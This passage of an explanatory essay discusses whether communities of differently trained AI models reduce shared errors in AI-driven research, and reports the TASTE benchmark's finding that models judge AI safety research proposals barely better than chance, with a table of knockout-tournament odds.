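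Bowkis and colleagues argue this point but don't measure how often AI-written studies share errors or show that human researchers would share fewer. They also trace shared errors to human reviewers and common research methods, and both sources would remain even if every agent ran on a different model. A larger number of varied studies could make matters worse if reviewers have less time for each. Among other remedies, they propose having an agent condense a large body of work into a few new, highly informative results that people can check properly.

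### A community of different models

Using several kinds of model could address both the narrow search and the shared errors. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that AI developers should build communities of different models instead of concentrating on one very capable model. They draw on research on human groups suggesting that a varied group explores more solutions and takes longer to settle on a misleading one. Some members of such a group can also take risks while others focus on accuracy.

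Research on stomach ulcers is an example of scientists settling on an explanation too soon. For decades, most researchers blamed excess acid. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and work on that explanation nearly stopped. A few researchers continued that work, and others eventually showed that bacteria were responsible. If everyone had followed the early evidence, the correct explanation might have disappeared.

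Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a mathematical result by Hong and Page, in which a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones. The result assumes that wherever one member gets stuck, another can make progress, which isn't true of models that get stuck in the same places. Different companies' models share many of their most common answers, but groups that mixed models wrote more varied proposals in Chen and colleagues' larger test, so the assumption may partly hold.

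The philosophers describe three ways to make agents differ: sampling less likely words, prompting them to take different perspectives, and using models with different training data or designs. They are inconsistent about prompts. They write that different perspectives can bring the benefits of variety without a second model, but also that a model criticizing its own work will usually share the gaps that caused the error. Prompts may be enough to produce more ideas but not to catch mistakes. For checking safety evidence, a model with different training is probably the better choice.

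Singer and Garzino Demo also suggest limiting communication by splitting agents into separate groups that share only finished work, so that a cautious leader can't stop a risky idea before anyone has developed it. They expect such communities to be easy to maintain because disagreement causes no personal friction among AI models. But they don't account for the expense of training a very different model, or the possibility that a weaker model's ideas would be different but worse. The paper reports no experiments, so its case for AI depends on how well findings about people apply to AI models.

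### Choosing from a wider pool

A wider pool of ideas helps only if someone can pick out the good ones. When a problem's outcomes can be graded, agents can test many ideas and keep the best. For other problems, a person or a model has to judge proposals before anyone knows how they will turn out.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for a set of research questions, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would share this preference 77% of the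 time.

Guessing would give a score between about 40% and 60% in most tests of this size, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Strong general ability doesn't seem to be enough to do well, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how closely each one answers it. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a research team with a pool of competing ideas would need a model to compare answers to the same question.

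Small differences in accuracy add up when a judge makes many choices. Suppose proposals compete in a knockout tournament, and the judge has the same chance of choosing correctly in every round. The best proposal must win three rounds in a pool of eight and six in a pool of 64.

| Accuracy of each choice | Best of 8 proposals wins | Best of 64 proposals wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 13% | 2% |
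| 60% | 22% | 5% |
| 77% | 46% | 21% |

The best proposal in the larger pool will usually be better, but the judge is less likely to choose it. Real choices could also be harder than those in the benchmark, because it leaves out pairs that the researchers gave similar scores.

*TASTE* may understate what careful judges could do. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model used little reasoning and had no web search. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, not whether the proposals would succeed, so a model would score worse for correctly favoring an idea the experts disliked. One model wrote every proposal, so the scores don't show whether a judge would recognize a good idea outside that model's usual range. One way to find out would be to add to the benchmark the 93 proposals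 by human researchers on which Baig and colleagues based many of their questions.
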